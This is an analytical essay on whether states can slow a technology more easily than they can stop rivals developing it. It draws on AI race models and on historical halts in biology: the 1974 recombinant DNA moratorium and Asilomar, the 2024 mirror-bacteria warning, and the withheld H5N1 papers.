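# Whether states can slow a technology more easily than they can stop a rival from developing it

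## The claim and the reasoning behind it

In a technology race, states compete to be the first to develop a powerful new technology. The race for the atomic bomb is the standard example, and many people now describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, states build more of the weapons they already have.

A government worried about where a race is heading can use restraint at home or denial. *Restraint at home* means limiting research, publication, funding or development within its own jurisdiction. *Denial* means trying to delay or prevent the rival's development, by means ranging from secrecy and export controls to sabotage and military strikes. Either can change the *pace* of the technology, which is how fast its capabilities advance, and the *lead*, which is the time by which one developer is ahead of another.

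Some writers on technology races infer that a state can slow a technology more easily than it can stop a rival from developing it, because a state's power over laboratories, funds and journals ends at its border. On this view, the state can choose how fast, and so how dangerously, the technology advances, but it cannot readily choose whether the rival develops it first. The claim can be used to argue either that a worried government should slow down, because its own speed is what it controls, or that slowing down is pointless, because the rival will carry on regardless.

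### A passage about biology and war

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) briefly argue that states have far more control over the level of risk in a technology race than over whether a war breaks out. The risk they mean is of a disaster that harms everyone, such as a pathogen escaping from the laboratory developing it as a weapon. In ordinary arms races, they note, the main dangers are war and wasted money. They give the example of a state that could keep risk to a minimum by forbidding the publication of most biological research, which would slow the research but not stop it. States can therefore balance the danger of moving fast against the danger that a rival is first.

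In that passage, Emery-Xu and colleagues make a comparison with war. They do not compare a state's control over its own risk with its control over a rival's programme. If anything, their conclusion implies that a state has some influence over who comes first, since it can improve its chance of winning by taking less care. The broader claim about rivals is an inference from their argument and needs its own support.

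The biological example is also a thought experiment. They cite no state that banned most publication in biology, so they have no measured slowdown, and "more slowly" could mean a delay of months or of decades. A publication ban would limit what outsiders can learn from the work, but they concede in a note that accidental infections in secure laboratories would continue even under so harsh a rule.

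### What a government controls at home

The first argument for the claim is that a government can license, inspect, fine or close a laboratory at home, but not one in a rival state. Germany, for instance, banned genetic research on human embryos in 1990 without needing any other country's consent. Cutting funding is often quicker, because a state that pays for most of the research in a field can slow it without prosecuting anyone or passing a new law.

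How much a government can slow a technology by withholding funding depends on who else funds it. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that academic institutions still make most of the fundamental advances in the life sciences, while large laboratories outside the academic system drive progress in AI. Withholding grants can therefore slow academic biology, but it would have little effect on an AI company that raises its own capital, so slowing that company takes regulation.

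The number and size of facilities also matter. Inspectors can watch a handful of reactors or enrichment plants, but they have far less hope of watching every small team that can do genetic engineering with ordinary equipment. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because large, conspicuous sites also make a rival's programme easier to find and to cut off from parts.

Laws that forbid research have a mixed record even where a government's authority is undisputed. Most obviously, scientists can leave. When some countries restricted work on embryonic stem cells, prominent researchers took jobs in places with looser rules. An international ban would leave them nowhere to go, but states find it very hard to agree on one. Every government that took a position at the United Nations opposed reproductive cloning, but the effort to ban it faltered because they disagreed about whether to ban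 cloning for medical research too.

Legislators also write such laws badly. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, bills in five US states defined human cloning in a way that appeared to outlaw identical twins but did not cover the technique that had produced Dolly. A law may also stay in force long after the science behind it is outdated. In 1958 Congress prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not revise the rule until 1996.

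Two further difficulties concern judgement more than drafting. Nobody can tell in advance which line of research will turn out to be dangerous, so a ban meant to prevent a weapon may also prevent a vaccine. Interest groups also use research bills for other ends. Members of the US Congress, for example, held up a ban on reproductive cloning, which almost everyone wanted, to get a wider ban.

This evidence, most of it from biology, counts against outright prohibition. A government that limits publication or trims a budget avoids some of these problems, since it can reverse a funding decision the following year. But the departure of stem-cell researchers shows that the claim is ambiguous. A state that halts work at home slows its own programme, but it slows the technology only to the extent that the work does not resume elsewhere. A country with most of the world's specialists can change the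 pace of development everywhere, while one with a tenth of them mainly changes its own position relative to other countries.

The best-known objection to technological restraint comes from the mathematician von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which *Fortune* printed in June 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He thought it impossible "to separate the lions from the lambs", because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere. As evidence, he cited attempts to keep secret military science apart from open science, which had only ever succeeded briefly, "lasting perhaps half a decade". He guessed that a division of a field into useful and harmful subjects would dissolve within ten years.

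Von Neumann then considered a ban. He argued that it would have to be enforced worldwide, because the military value of the harmful techniques would reward whoever broke it. An authority able to do that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He also believed that industrial civilisation would accept a prohibition on invention only if the disasters it feared had already happened.

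He offered no data for the half-decade, which is one well-placed man's estimate. The estimate also counts against both sides of the comparison, because military secrecy is a form of denial, and if secrets last five years, denial by secrecy lasts about as long. He conceded that for military secrets even a gain of a few years may be important. He demanded a lasting separation only for the larger crisis of technology.

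Clancy takes up that concession. He argues that if AI may soon transform society, several years in which protective technologies advance ahead of dangerous ones could matter a good deal, even if that lead later disappears. He adds that steering science towards other goals is a different policy from slowing it, and that von Neumann's argument applies less strongly to steering.

Slowing a technology has drawbacks of its own, which the claim tends to leave out. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He also describes an economic argument that a slower pace can be more dangerous. Rich societies spend more on safety, so a society that grows quickly may pass through its most dangerous years sooner. Whether it does depends on how fast protective work matures compared with the threat, so a government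 that slows everything equally delays the threat without necessarily making people safer.

### How the race model works

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model around the *safety-performance trade-off*, the choice between effort spent on making a technology safe and effort spent on getting it first. Two states take part. Each begins with a research capability, x, which stands for advantages such as national income and military spending. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety costs performance, k, one for one:

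k = x − s

Performance does not settle the race by itself, because research involves luck. The chance that state i beats state j follows what economists call a logistic contest function:

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number m, or *decisiveness*, is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.1 in performance wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and practically always if m is 100.

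The winner then puts the technology to use. With probability s this goes well and the winner receives 1. With probability 1 − s there is a disaster, and both states receive 0. If the rival wins and avoids disaster, the losing state receives 1 − η. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for *enmity*: how much a state loses when its rival wins instead of itself. At η = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Near zero, a state hardly minds who wins. Putting these together, state i chooses its safety to maximise

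sᵢ·P(i wins) + (1 − η)·sⱼ·P(j wins)

In the formula, when decisiveness (m) is low, a state that cuts corners barely improves its chance of winning, so it stays careful. When m is high, even a tiny gain in performance may decide the race, so the state is strongly tempted to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows which approach will succeed, and high decisiveness with the final stage of development or with a technology that improves on an existing one.

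The clearest case is the one in which both states know each other's capabilities and m grows without limit, so that the better performer wins for certain. Call the gap between the leader's capability and the laggard's Δ (delta). It plays the part of the lead, though the model measures it in units of capability and not in months. The two states then choose:

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

laggard's safety = (1 − η) × min(1, Δ/η)

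If a leader has x = 1 and a laggard has x = 0.55, Δ is 0.45. With enmity at 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, and the laggard chooses a tenth of that, 0.05. Performance is x minus safety, so it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the leader and 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5 for the laggard. The leader has given up its whole 0.45 lead to be safer than the laggard. In the limit it still wins, by a margin that approaches zero, and its safety level of 0.5 then leaves an even chance of disaster.

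Neither state can do better by changing its level of safety. If the laggard cut its safety a little further, it would win, but with a technology that works less than 5 per cent of the time. Losing to a leader whose safety is 0.5 is worth (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.05 to the laggard, so it would gain nothing from the cut. The leader would fall behind and lose if it raised its safety at all, and if it lowered its safety, it would run a greater risk in a race it was already winning.

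If enmity falls to 0.5 and capabilities stay the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.9 and the laggard's to 0.45. Their performance is again equal, at 0.1 each, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The laggard is less willing to take risks because it now gains something from a safe victory by the leader, and the leader needs less speed to stay in front. A narrower gap in capabilities raises the chance of disaster, as the last row below shows.

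| Enmity (η) | Capability gap (Δ) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Performance of each | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 89% |

This limiting case reproduces the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI and the team with the highest score for capability minus safety always wins. In that model too, the leading team's safety equals the gap divided by enmity. The later paper uses a contest function to add luck, so it can also model races in which a small advantage does not guarantee victory.

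Both papers also cover what happens when states know less about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open knowledge of capabilities can reduce the danger, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, but can also increase it, because two states that learn they are level may both abandon caution. In their simulation with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge was the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness was above about 6.

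### What the arithmetic leaves open

A state controls its own safety level, but in the model, raising it can make disaster more likely. Suppose the leader in the first example raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.6. Its performance drops to 0.4 and the laggard wins. If the laggard's safety stays at 0.05, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 95. If the laggard responds by raising its own safety to just under 0.15, the chance is still about 85 per cent. With decisiveness (m) at 1, the same step from level performance would have reduced the leader's chance of winning by only about two and a half percentage points. The value of restraint at home therefore depends heavily on decisiveness, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to measure in any real race.

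The model cannot show that restraint is easier than denial, because it assumes the asymmetry. Each state sets its own safety and takes its rival's capability as given, and neither can embargo, sabotage or bomb the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify holding capabilities fixed by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to raise their military budgets by much. That is a reason to ignore slow changes in a state's own strength, but it has no bearing on whether an outsider could set a programme back.

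A more recent model has the same feature. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less weight to risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that countries guide the pace of development, can always speed up by moving resources away from safety, and that exactly one of the two will build the technology. Under these assumptions, the countries' choices can affect who builds the technology and how carefully, but can't prevent it from being built. They find that both countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it does not.

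The rules do not allow denial, but suppose the leader in the first example could push the laggard's capability down from 0.55 to 0.45. The gap would widen to 0.55, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.61, and the chance of disaster would fall to 39 per cent. Setting the rival back would make the race safer even though the rival is still in it. But an embargo or an air strike may also deepen enmity. If enmity starts at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.9. If the same act of denial then raises enmity to 0.7, the leader's safety drops to 0.79, and the race becomes more dangerous. The drawbacks of such measures, and how often they work, are historical questions.

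The modellers also fix the number of competitors in advance. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity and the range of capabilities are both set at 1 and no team knows its own strength, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. On those figures, keeping a newcomer out would be valuable, but the model does not cover whether anyone could do it.

### What "more easily" can mean

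The claim is ambiguous because "more easily" may refer to legal power, technical feasibility or political will, and a state can have one without the others.

The claim is strongest on legal power, because a parliament can bind its own citizens but not a rival's. But constitutional protection of speech may stop a government from censoring its own scientists, though it is unclear how far the US Constitution protects research itself because the courts have hardly tested the question. Export controls can also reach foreign companies that depend on a state's goods.

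Whether denial is technically feasible depends on the technology. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, whereas the main obstacle to nuclear terrorism was access to materials. A state can withhold materials at the border, but it has a harder time withholding skill, which travels with people and which AI may make less scarce. So denying a rival one technology may be quite practical while denying the same rival another is nearly hopeless.

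Governments may well be more willing to deny a technology to rivals than to restrain their own development of it, which runs against the claim. Restraint at home burdens a government's own scientists, companies and soldiers, who can complain and vote, while denial largely burdens foreigners. Abraham and colleagues note that successive US administrations have used trade and industrial policy both to promote technology at home and to keep important inputs from competitors, which suggests that they did not find it easier to hold themselves back.

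Fear of a rival makes a state less willing to go slowly, even when the fear is mistaken. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race for intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of their missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the error, it had about 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. It did not hold back, although it had full legal and technical control of its own pace throughout.

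The wording of the claim also biases the comparison, because it sets *slowing* a technology at home against *stopping* a rival, and slowing something is nearly always easier than stopping it. A fair test compares delay at home with delay abroad, and a complete halt at home with a complete halt abroad. Delaying a rival is often enough for a state that cares mainly about who develops the technology first, but it may only postpone the danger for a state that fears the technology in anyone's hands, or in one particular rival's.

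South Africa's nuclear programme shows why it matters whether an embargo slows a programme or stops it. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States grew suspicious and embargoed exports of nuclear fuel, yet South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The embargo did not stop the programme, though it may have delayed it by an amount we cannot infer from the finished weapons. South Africa dismantled the weapons in 1990 and 1991, but the embargo did not necessarily cause this just because it came first.

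Cases would support the claim if a government's decision measurably slowed a technology at home while a rival kept to its schedule despite serious efforts to hold it back. Cases would count against it if researchers evaded the limits or moved abroad, or if the government abandoned its own restraint as soon as a rival seemed close. So would cases in which efforts to deny a rival the technology delayed it by several years more easily than the government could have delayed its own work by as long. It is hard to estimate what would have happened without the measure in any of these cases, because programmes also run late through bad management, lack of money or scientific mistakes. Publication counts are a poor guide to whether a programme has slowed, since one that goes secret also stops publishing.

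## Halts called by biologists: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice asked their own profession to stop a line of work. In 1974 they halted recombinant DNA experiments that several laboratories were already planning, and in 2024 they called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Neither appeal came from a government, so they are only indirect evidence of what states can do. But the US government soon took over the 1974 halt, and by 2026 researchers were urging governments to act on the 2024 appeal.

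### The letter of July 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. They put the joined DNA into bacteria, mostly *Escherichia coli*, which copied it as they multiplied. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so a gene added in a laboratory might end up in microbes that infect people.

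Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already given up his own plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were asking for the materials to do the same kind of experiment. In April 1974 he and a small committee of the US National Academy of Sciences met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and agreed to ask everyone to wait.

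In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories also urged caution over inserting animal DNA of any kind, but did not ask for a halt to gene splicing as a whole. They admitted that they were acting on a possible risk and had hardly any data.

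Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was easier because the halt was narrow and few laboratories could yet do the work. It also helped that the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done much to develop the technique, so the people with the largest lead were giving up some of it.

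In Britain, a government working party examined the same experiments and reported to Parliament in January 1975. "Everyone" can only refer to laboratories that worked openly, because the Soviet Union secretly began using gene splicing to develop weapons in the 1970s.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists from several countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the halt should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and described four levels of precaution. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, later used a similar scale numbered P1 to P4.

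| Asilomar level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions | NIH level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | P1 |
| Low | New gene combinations that should not make a microbe much more harmful | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | P2 |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure lower than outside, weakened bacteria | P3 |
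| High | Damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests | P4 |

Weakened bacteria did the most to allow research to restart. Participants realised they could breed strains that would barely survive outside a laboratory, and Berg and colleagues thought such strains could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. A few kinds of work stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes and cloning toxin genes.

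The Asilomar statement was not binding. In June 1976 the NIH gave it some force by issuing guidelines and making compliance a condition of its grants. The guidelines combined the four levels of physical containment with three grades of weakened bacteria, so a laboratory could sometimes use a weaker strain instead of a more secure room. Scientists who broke the rules could lose public funding, but companies that took none were free to ignore them. The early biotechnology firms generally said they would comply anyway. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to cover private work, but passed none.

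The halt lasted longer for some experiments than for others. The voluntary moratorium ended at Asilomar after seven months, except for the work that the meeting deferred. American laboratories then followed provisional rules for another 16 months, until the NIH guidelines came out. Some had to wait longer because they needed a specially weakened strain, and the NIH did not approve the first one until late 1976. Britain set up its own advisory group that year, and other European countries adapted the American or the British rules, so scientists had little to gain from moving abroad to escape them.

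The strict period was short. At the end of 1978 the NIH published revised guidelines, effective January 1979, that lowered the required containment level for many experiments and exempted others. In 1980 the agency moved most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level. By then, years of experiments had caused no known illness, and specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the strain was very unlikely to become dangerous. Berg and colleagues had always intended the precautions to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved.

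### The race to make human insulin

The rules came into force as several groups were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cows. Supplies were limited, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) explains that this insulin caused bad reactions in some patients. Eli Lilly, the main American producer, wanted a replacement. JDRF's *Genetically Engineered Human Insulin Created* reports that Lilly brought research teams together on 24 and 25 May 1976, a month before the NIH issued its guidelines.

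Walter Gilbert led a group at Harvard, and Howard Goodman and William Rutter led another at the University of California, San Francisco. Genentech worked with chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, helped to found Genentech two years later as a business based on the technique.

The rules treated their methods differently. Harvard and San Francisco copied the insulin gene from animal tissue, beginning with rats. At City of Hope, Keiichi Itakura and his colleagues built the human gene from chemicals. Berg and colleagues had warned in 1975 that DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They were much less worried about pure DNA with a known and harmless function. A gene assembled from chemicals contained only what the chemists had put there, so Genentech could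 use an ordinary laboratory. With the bacteria then approved, a group that copied the gene from human tissue needed P4, the highest containment level.

Harvard's work was first delayed by its own city. In July 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned all experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, and it did not lift the ban until February 1977. The ban applied only within the city, so Lydia Villa-Komaroff, who was working on insulin with Gilbert, moved to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State to continue.

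Early in 1977 the San Francisco scientists used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. This probably delayed them by a few months at most, and in May they were still the first to announce that they had cloned the rat insulin gene. Their next problem was unrelated to safety. Gilbert told The Harvard Crimson (1978) that they could not get the bacteria to make insulin from the gene.

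Gilbert's group got bacteria to produce insulin from the rat gene in the summer of 1978. He still listed making human insulin among the problems ahead, according to *Harvard Group Produces Insulin From Bacteria*, printed in the student newspaper that July. Because of the NIH's containment rules, and because it had no P4 laboratory it could use at home, his group took the human gene to Porton Down, the British government's centre for research on germ warfare. DNALC's *Producing rat insulin using recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* attributes the journey to the moratorium, but the moratorium had ended three years before.

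When Harvard's team was at Porton Down in September 1978, trying to clone the human insulin gene, Genentech had already produced human insulin in bacteria. *The New Insulin*, in Invention & Technology, dates that result to August, and the company announced it on 6 September. By later accounts, the Harvard attempt failed because rat material had contaminated the samples and the team had cloned the rat gene again.

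Harvard may not have lost the race because of the P4 rule. Harvard first got bacteria to make any kind of insulin only a few weeks before Genentech succeeded, and the trip took about a month. If the rule had been looser in 1976, Gilbert might have started with the human gene and saved much more time, but nobody can measure that delay because he never tried the experiment. Genentech suffered no obvious delay. Lilly's version of its insulin reached patients in 1982, after regulators approved it.

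Genentech might well have won even without the guidelines. A study in the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes the company's commercial success to its having different goals from university departments. Genentech had no income and needed a product, and the chemical method suited a firm that wanted only one protein.

The insulin race also does not fit the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. The NIH guidelines made one method slow and inconvenient but barely restricted another, which turned out to be faster. The guidelines may have affected who won, but there is little sign that they delayed human insulin. The restrictions were closer to what Clancy calls steering than to slowing.

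### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost exclusively uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, explained that immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to deal with bacteria whose molecules are reversed. A mirror bacterium that escaped could infect people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections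 in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species. They also did not trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and somebody else could remove any built-in safeguards.

Most of the authors had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They thought the capability was "at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that institutions not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders not support it. They also wanted controls on a few of the steps towards making them. They did not propose restricting the study of individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in drugs, or most work on synthetic cells.

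Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) first reported that scientists wanted a ban, then corrected this to a halt. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a government rule against the research would be a ban. But the scientists had no power to impose one, and they offered their proposal as a starting point for discussion.

Governments had helped to create the problem by funding research. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group aiming to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders had supported related work. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects, and the scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. It is hard to know how much the warning contributed, because some of those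 scientists had changed their minds before they published it.

Estimates of the time available vary. Nicholas Talbot, a co-author, said in The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* that the group had spoken up potentially decades before any danger would arise. Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) still put the capability at least a decade away, but it seems to repeat the 2024 estimate rather than make its own.

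### The response in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, participants at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it to be safe. Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's ethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Two American foundations, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms, according to ECOticias.

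Official bodies have mostly offered advice. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board wrote in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. Britain's main public funder of research has only added mirror biology to a list of topics that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium at once.

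This agreement is less independent than it looks. The scientists who issued the warning organise discussions through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the US National Academies to hold its workshop. The conclusions may still be right, but several meetings of like-minded people are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

People who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about how close to one research should be allowed to get. The WHO reports that some scientists regard a mirror ribosome, the structure a cell would use to make mirror proteins, as a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but he told Ireland that he could accept its use in manufacturing if it never went into a cell. At a panel in 2026, Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA argued for narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks, according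 to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Narrow rules interfere less with useful research, but they also let laboratories get closer to making a mirror bacterium.

Chinese scientists took part from the start. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen and Shanghai and at Tianjin University co-wrote the 2024 warning, which drew on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, an earlier code of conduct for scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, could therefore write that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria.

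Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory has built some of the most advanced mirror molecules, is the important exception. *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026), from the technology newsletter SNS, describes him as the only leading researcher in the field who did not sign the joint warning. It says that he does not want to stop, but does not make clear what he would be stopping. The title of his 2025 essay in *Nature*, included in the Zhu Lab's publication list, is a question about whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. The warning's signatories want research on mirror molecules to continue, so his refusal to give up that work does not by itself mean that he wants to make a living mirror cell.

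Others have objected to the science. Dr Perrin, an immunologist, complained in AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, that the warning included too little about how the immune system could respond and about the many drugs that might help. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin also criticised the warning when it came out.

Perrin's point about drugs now looks weaker than the one about immunity. Simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, though nobody has yet confirmed this in a laboratory. It is less certain that immune systems would miss a mirror bacterium, because some of the sugars they use to recognise cells already exist in both mirror-image forms. Fady wants scientists to test this with harmless mirror molecules, which would show whether the fear is justified without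 bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

By the autumn of 2026 some biologists thought they had less time than they had expected. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports from a meeting in Singapore that the Harvard geneticist George Church, one of the 2024 authors, pointed to two recent advances. One was SpudCell, a simple synthetic cell announced in July that can feed, grow and copy itself. The other was his own laboratory's work on how cells assemble proteins. Neither was an attempt to make mirror life. In November, Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which would help with monitoring but would not stop an organism that had already spread. The halt still depended on scientists' promises, funders' refusals and non-binding recommendations.

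### What each halt cost, and who enforced it

The scientists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA gave up experiments they could have done that year. The scientists who warned about mirror life gave up much less, since the work was years away and nobody had a lead. They also saw little to gain from it. Carnegie contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. No country needs to race to make mirror bacteria, because they would be a disaster for that country too.

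Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) are less confident that everyone will see it this way. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation, they warn that somebody might dismiss the danger, or believe they could control a mirror organism and use it as a weapon. They consider secrecy impractical and destabilising because the materials and skills already exist around the world. They want the United States to approach China first and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This promise makes sense only because having its own mirror bacterium would not protect a country from a rival's.

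States played a larger part in the recombinant DNA case. Scientists started the moratorium themselves, although the NIH and the National Science Foundation helped fund the Asilomar committee's work. The scientists had promised to pause for a few months, but the NIH then imposed rules that lasted several years. It could do this because it funded so much of the research. The NIH faced no known rival whose progress might have tempted it to drop the rules early, and it relaxed them because the danger seemed smaller than scientists had feared.

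Some funders have begun to apply the same pressure to mirror biology, which also depends on grants. But an American funder can refuse only its own applicants. If Zhu or anyone else in China decided to build a mirror cell, it would be up to Chinese institutions and the Chinese government to stop the work, which is why Kalra and colleagues begin with China.

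## Influenza experiments: withheld papers and withdrawn funding

The dispute over bird flu began in 2011, after two teams had already finished their experiments, whereas in 1974 biologists had halted experiments before doing them. Each team had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Over the next 15 years governments and scientists tried to restrain such work, usually called gain-of-function research, by holding back papers, pausing experiments and withdrawing funding.

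People nearly always catch H5N1 from animals, and they do not catch it easily. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, count 854 recorded human infections by 2016, of which 52 per cent were fatal. The fatality rate in the 1918 flu pandemic was about 2.5 per cent. They estimate that a strain as deadly as H5N1 that spread from person to person would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. The true fatality rate of H5N1 is probably lower than 52 per cent, because doctors tend to miss mild cases. The laboratory strains were also less deadly to ferrets than the natural virus.

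### Two papers and an advisory board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is an expert panel that advises the US government on research that someone could misuse. In November 2011 it recommended that both teams leave key details of their methods out of their papers, which *Science* and *Nature* were considering. The government made the recommendation public on 20 December.

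This was only a request, since the board had no binding powers and the authors and editors made the final decision, as Evans and colleagues explain. In an earlier case, in 2005, the board unanimously supported publishing a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, but Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published it whatever the board decided.

At the end of March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the bird flu papers and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published the first on 2 May and *Science* the second on 22 June, a little over four and six months after the public request. Ordinary editing would have taken some of that time.

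The delay limited what other scientists could read but did not undo what the two teams had learned. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so other flu researchers already knew the experiment could work. Nobody measured whether the missing details held back any other laboratory, and six months is a short time in a field where one study can take years.

The board had wanted people with a legitimate need, such as public-health officials, to receive the full papers, but no one found a way to arrange this. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, described the difficulties at a meeting covered in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Somebody would have to hold the data and decide who could see it, and a university that received it could hardly keep it confidential. In 2012 *Nature* adopted a general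 policy of not publishing papers with key findings removed. It sought technical assessments of the risk for six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none of them because of that risk.

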